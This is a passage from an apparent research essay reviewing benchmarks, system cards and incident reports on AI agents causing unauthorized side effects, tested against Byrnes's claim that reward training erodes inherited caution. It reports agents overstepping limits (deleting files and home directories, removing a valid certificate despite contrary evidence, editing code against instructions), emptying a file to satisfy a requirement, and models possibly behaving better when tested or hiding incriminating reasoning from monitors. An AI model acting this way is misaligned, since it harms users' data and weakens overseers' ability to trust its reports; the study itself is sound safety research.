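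One reader objected that a model trained by reward might keep the human-like goals it started with. Byrnes replied with a thought experiment in which millions of language models work in a sealed box for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make progress, the models need a method for deciding which new ideas to keep. He believes this method would have to select ideas by their results, and that the influence of pretraining would gradually fade. In the calculation above, this is roughly like letting β fall towards zero.

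His claim about imitation looks weaker than it did in February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model in September, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop new ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI trains its reasoning models with reinforcement learning. Astra falls well short of the superintelligence Byrnes has in mind, but if he is right that going far beyond human examples requires search, language models may already be on his second path. Their inherited caution should then be weakening, and tests of recent agents might show it.

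### Office tasks with a list of permitted changes

The most carefully designed of these tests is SABench, the benchmark from *Task Success Is Not Enough*. For each of its 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, the researchers specified in advance which changes the user had authorized. A program replays the agent's actions and computes

unauthorized changes = changes made − (authorized changes + routine bookkeeping)

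The only bookkeeping allowed is marking an email as read while handling it. Each task also contains one of four kinds of trap.

| Trap | Example of an unauthorized change | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous request | Forwarding one of two emails that match the request, without asking which | 38.8% |
| Overreach | Answering a customer and also commenting on a linked internal ticket | 11.0% |
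| Wrong target | Replying to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
| Knock-on effects | Moving a meeting and sending outside partners invitations nobody requested | 6.5% |

The researchers ran each of the 11 models once on every task. The last column shows how often each model, given an ambiguous request, changed something before asking a question.

| Model | Reached the goal | Made unauthorized changes | Acted on an ambiguous request |
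|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.6% | 5.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 7.5% | 26.7% |
| GLM-5 | 89.0% | 11.9% | 28.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.0% | 12.4% | 37.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.5% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6% | 13.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89.5% | 17.4% | 33.3% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 85.6% | 18.4% | 37.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 90.0% | 18.9% | 48.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 87.6% | 23.9% | 62.2% |
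| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 90.5% | 25.9% | 60.0% |

The overall rate was 15.2%, but the worst model's rate was 4.7 times the best model's. The first section reported that 12.8% of runs that reached the goal included an unauthorized change. That figure comes mostly from the way SABench scores ambiguous tasks. These tasks have no goal to check, so SABench counts the goal as met even if the agent forwards the wrong email. They account for 192 of the 252 successful runs with unauthorized changes. On clear requests, only 4.1% of successful runs included one.

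The standard instructions told every model to ask when a request was ambiguous, so the 38.8% is a poor result. But people don't always agree on what counts as unauthorized. When three people judged 106 possible changes, they reached no clear majority on 28. They mostly agreed with the benchmark on the rest, but considered six of the changes it forbids acceptable. A helpful colleague might, for instance, comment on a linked ticket.

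Even an agent that cared only about the task would leave most of a mailbox alone, because changing it takes extra steps. The other 85% of runs therefore don't prove that the agents are cautious by default.

The researchers also tested whether a one-line rule in the prompt helps. One rule was to stop and ask before writing to anyone outside the workspace or changing something the user hadn't named. The other was to list planned changes before making them. They tried both on 115 tasks, including all the ambiguous ones. Each cell shows the share of runs with unauthorized changes, followed by the share that reached the goal.

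| Model | No extra rule | Ask first | List changes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18.3%, 95.7% | 5.2%, 79.1% | 13.0%, 91.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 25.2%, 93.9% | 12.2%, 80.0% | 20.0%, 87.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 24.3%, 97.4% | 7.0%, 84.3% | 13.0%, 95.7% |

Requiring models to ask first removed at least half of the unauthorized changes for every model, but it also stopped many runs from reaching the goal. Requiring them to list the changes stopped fewer runs, though its benefit was statistically clear only for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rule to ask first added no information about what the user wanted, so some of the original failures must have occurred even though the model was able to stop and ask.

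### Coding agents that succeed and cause harm

Newer models still cause damage when a task's instructions make it likely. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) started from 200 ordinary coding tasks and had a language model make small changes to the instructions until an agent completed the task and also did something harmful. One task required a script that appends one file to another and is safe to run twice. An agent made the script safe to rerun by emptying the file it had appended, so that a second run had nothing to append, although the user had never asked it to change that file.

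The search used four agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3-235B), with up to five attempts per agent and task. It found a harmful version in 64% or 71% of cases, depending on which model rewrote the instructions. Chen and colleagues kept the 150 versions that two language models rated best, then tested four stronger agents on them.

| Agent | Completed the task | Completed it with the harm | Completed it without the harm |
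|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |
| Average | 95.1% | 58.2% | 37.0% |

Every task in the benchmark had already led a weaker agent to cause harm, so the 58.2% is not the rate to expect in everyday use. It does show that stronger agents often make the same mistakes. People checked a sample of 25 tasks and judged 84% valid, meaning the request was realistic, the user would not expect the harm, and the test detected the harm correctly.

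Emptying the file resembles driving through the vase because, in both, doing the damage is a quick way to meet the requirement. But the agent may have assumed that nobody needed the second file after the merge, and the final state of the disk would be the same whether or not it did.

Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, looked more closely at what agents knew before they caused damage. In each of 365 tasks, an agent sees correct work that someone wrongly blames for a later problem. The agent has evidence supporting the work but can't check the accusation, so it should leave the work alone and ask for more information. In one task, a manager blames a valid security certificate for a website error. The agent finds that the certificate has no replacement and that removing it would cut off secure access to the site, but removes it anyway.

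The 14 models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.5 and Kimi K3. MiniMax M2.7 did worst, damaging correct work in 60% of runs. Weaker models tended to accept the blame and act on it, while stronger ones often did the damage after finding evidence that the blame was misplaced. Ignorance can't explain those cases, but indifference to side effects could. So could a separate fault, a habit of deferring to whoever is complaining, which might come from training a model to please people.

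The results also changed when the same model ran in different harnesses, the programs that carry out an agent's commands. A check built into the harness reduced measured harm by 74%, but it relied on signals from the benchmark that ordinary software might not provide.

### Damage that users have reported

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from complaints. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 issues on the GitHub pages of 13 coding tools and models and confirmed 547 safety failures. They rated 326 of these high or critical in severity. In 134 cases, an agent permanently deleted code, data or system files without authorization. One agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code. In another case, a developer wrote "Do NOT modify any existing code, only ADD new code", but the agent changed a configuration file, which stopped the system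 from starting.

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. They also sorted the reports by cause, and a report could have several:

| Cause | Reports |
|---|---|
| The agent pursued the wrong goal, such as deleting files it should have archived | 76 |
| It understood the task but went beyond it | 50 |
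| It ignored an instruction | 38 |
| The instruction had dropped out of a long session | 28 |
| It used a tool incorrectly | 27 |
| It followed an attacker's instructions | 21 |

Some of these have little to do with what the agent values. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and erased the user's home directory, because "~" also stands for that directory. Zhong and colleagues found weaknesses in the harness in 218 of the reports, such as a filter that blocked one delete command but not another with the same effect.

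Neither study shows how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many sessions ended without a complaint, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a stray edit. The counts can't be used to rank the products either, because a popular tool will get more complaints than an obscure one.

Zhong and colleagues also built a file system that shows an agent what each command changed and lets it undo the change. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the changes seemed to fit the goal. Eleven tasks is a small sample, but this is the most encouraging evidence for default caution, because an agent with no concern for the files would have little reason to restore them. The result also suggests that agents cause some damage because they can't see what their commands do.

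### OpenAI's written rules and tests

Developers don't rely on pretraining alone to make agents careful. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to minimize side effects, and distinguishes between damage caused by misunderstanding the goal and damage caused by mistakes in carrying it out. To avoid the first, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when necessary. To limit the second, it should control side effects, among other measures. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves "while carefully controlling real-world side effects".

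These rules contain no baseline and no formula for impact, so the model has to judge what counts as a side effect using what it has learned about people. This avoids the trouble with air currents and fridgeons, but a model that misjudges what people care about will also misapply the rules.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a test of whether an agent can do a job without overwriting a user's own changes and data, which evaluators put in its way. Higher scores mean the agent does this better. OpenAI used to add cautious instructions to the prompt for earlier models, but it trained the caution into GPT-5.6 so that the model could also work more independently.

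| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and did the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Sol is the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models and Luna the smallest, so the more capable models were more careful here. But Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5. In separate coding tests, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user wanted, although OpenAI says the absolute rates are low. The models did well at asking for confirmation where a policy required it, scoring at least 0.98 for financial transactions and important messages.

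The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that after its release, the model wiped users' home directories in "a handful" of cases. It had tried to redirect a setting for temporary files and accidentally deleted the real home directory. OpenAI called this "an honest mistake", which seems a fair description of the faulty command but doesn't explain why the model didn't check what it would delete before running it.

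Astra appears to have reversed the trend. OpenAI found it significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions such as deleting data or making unauthorized transactions. In OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehavior. This is evidence against the simple prediction that models become less cautious as they become more capable.

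The improvement doesn't refute Byrnes, because OpenAI had worked directly on the problem, from choosing pretraining data to grading behavior during reinforcement learning. OpenAI warns that models may behave differently when they recognize a test, and that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. Astra is also less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the flags depended partly on that reasoning, some of the improvement may reflect Astra revealing less.

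### From behavior to reward

All these tests measure what agents do. If an agent deletes a user's files, a researcher would have to rule out other explanations before concluding that the agent's reward gives those files no weight.

| Explanation | Example | What should reduce the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread the request | It forwards the wrong one of two emails | A clearer request |
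| It made a mistake in carrying out the task | It erases the home directory instead of a file named "~" | Seeing what a command will change |
| It lost an instruction | A rule drops out of a long session | Storing the rule outside the conversation |
| It deferred to someone who was wrong | It removes a valid certificate after a complaint | Less reward for agreeing with people |
| Training rewarded the task and ignored the damage | It empties a file to meet a requirement | A penalty for the damage during training |

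Conversely, a model may be careful because of pretraining even though its training reward ignores side effects, as in the first row of the calculation about old drafts. Careful behavior is therefore weak evidence that the reward accounts for side effects.

The reward is also harder to inspect for language models. The robot in the hallway chooses its path by computing a reward, so an engineer can look up the weight that reward gives the vase. A trained language model usually produces its next action without computing a reward, and the reward that shaped it is a separate program that the developer used during training. A developer who kept that program could apply the test that changes one feature by scoring two records of the same task that differ only in an extra deletion. Outside researchers can't do this for most of the models named here.

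### Separating the causes

The cleanest experiment would start with three copies of one pretrained model. Researchers would reward one copy for finishing tasks, give another the same reward minus a penalty for unauthorized changes, and leave the third without reward training. All three would then do the same new tasks, and a program like SABench's would count their unauthorized changes.

The tasks should vary in how much an unauthorized change helps. Deleting the drafts would finish the job much sooner in some tasks, slightly sooner in others, and no sooner in the rest. If the earlier formula holds, the log-odds of deletion should rise linearly with the extra reward. The log-odds at zero extra reward measure the caution the model learned in pretraining, and the slope measures how easily reward overrides it.

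Before each run, researchers could ask a fresh copy of the agent which changes the user would accept. If it answers wrongly, the agent probably misread the request. If it answers correctly and the agent makes an unacceptable change anyway, misreading is an unlikely explanation. Researchers should also hide some of the tests among ordinary work, in case agents behave better when they recognize a test.

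Researchers could check whether a penalty teaches general caution by penalizing a model only for deleting files during training, then testing it on email and calendar tasks. If the model also became more careful on those tasks, it would have learned something broader than a list of forbidden actions.

The most important comparison for Byrnes's argument is between the copy without reward training and the copy rewarded only for finishing. Researchers would test the second copy repeatedly during training. If its unauthorized changes increased even where they brought no extra reward, its inherited caution would be fading, as he expects. If they increased only where they helped with the task, its default caution would still be helping to prevent accidents, and developers could concentrate on penalizing trade-offs.
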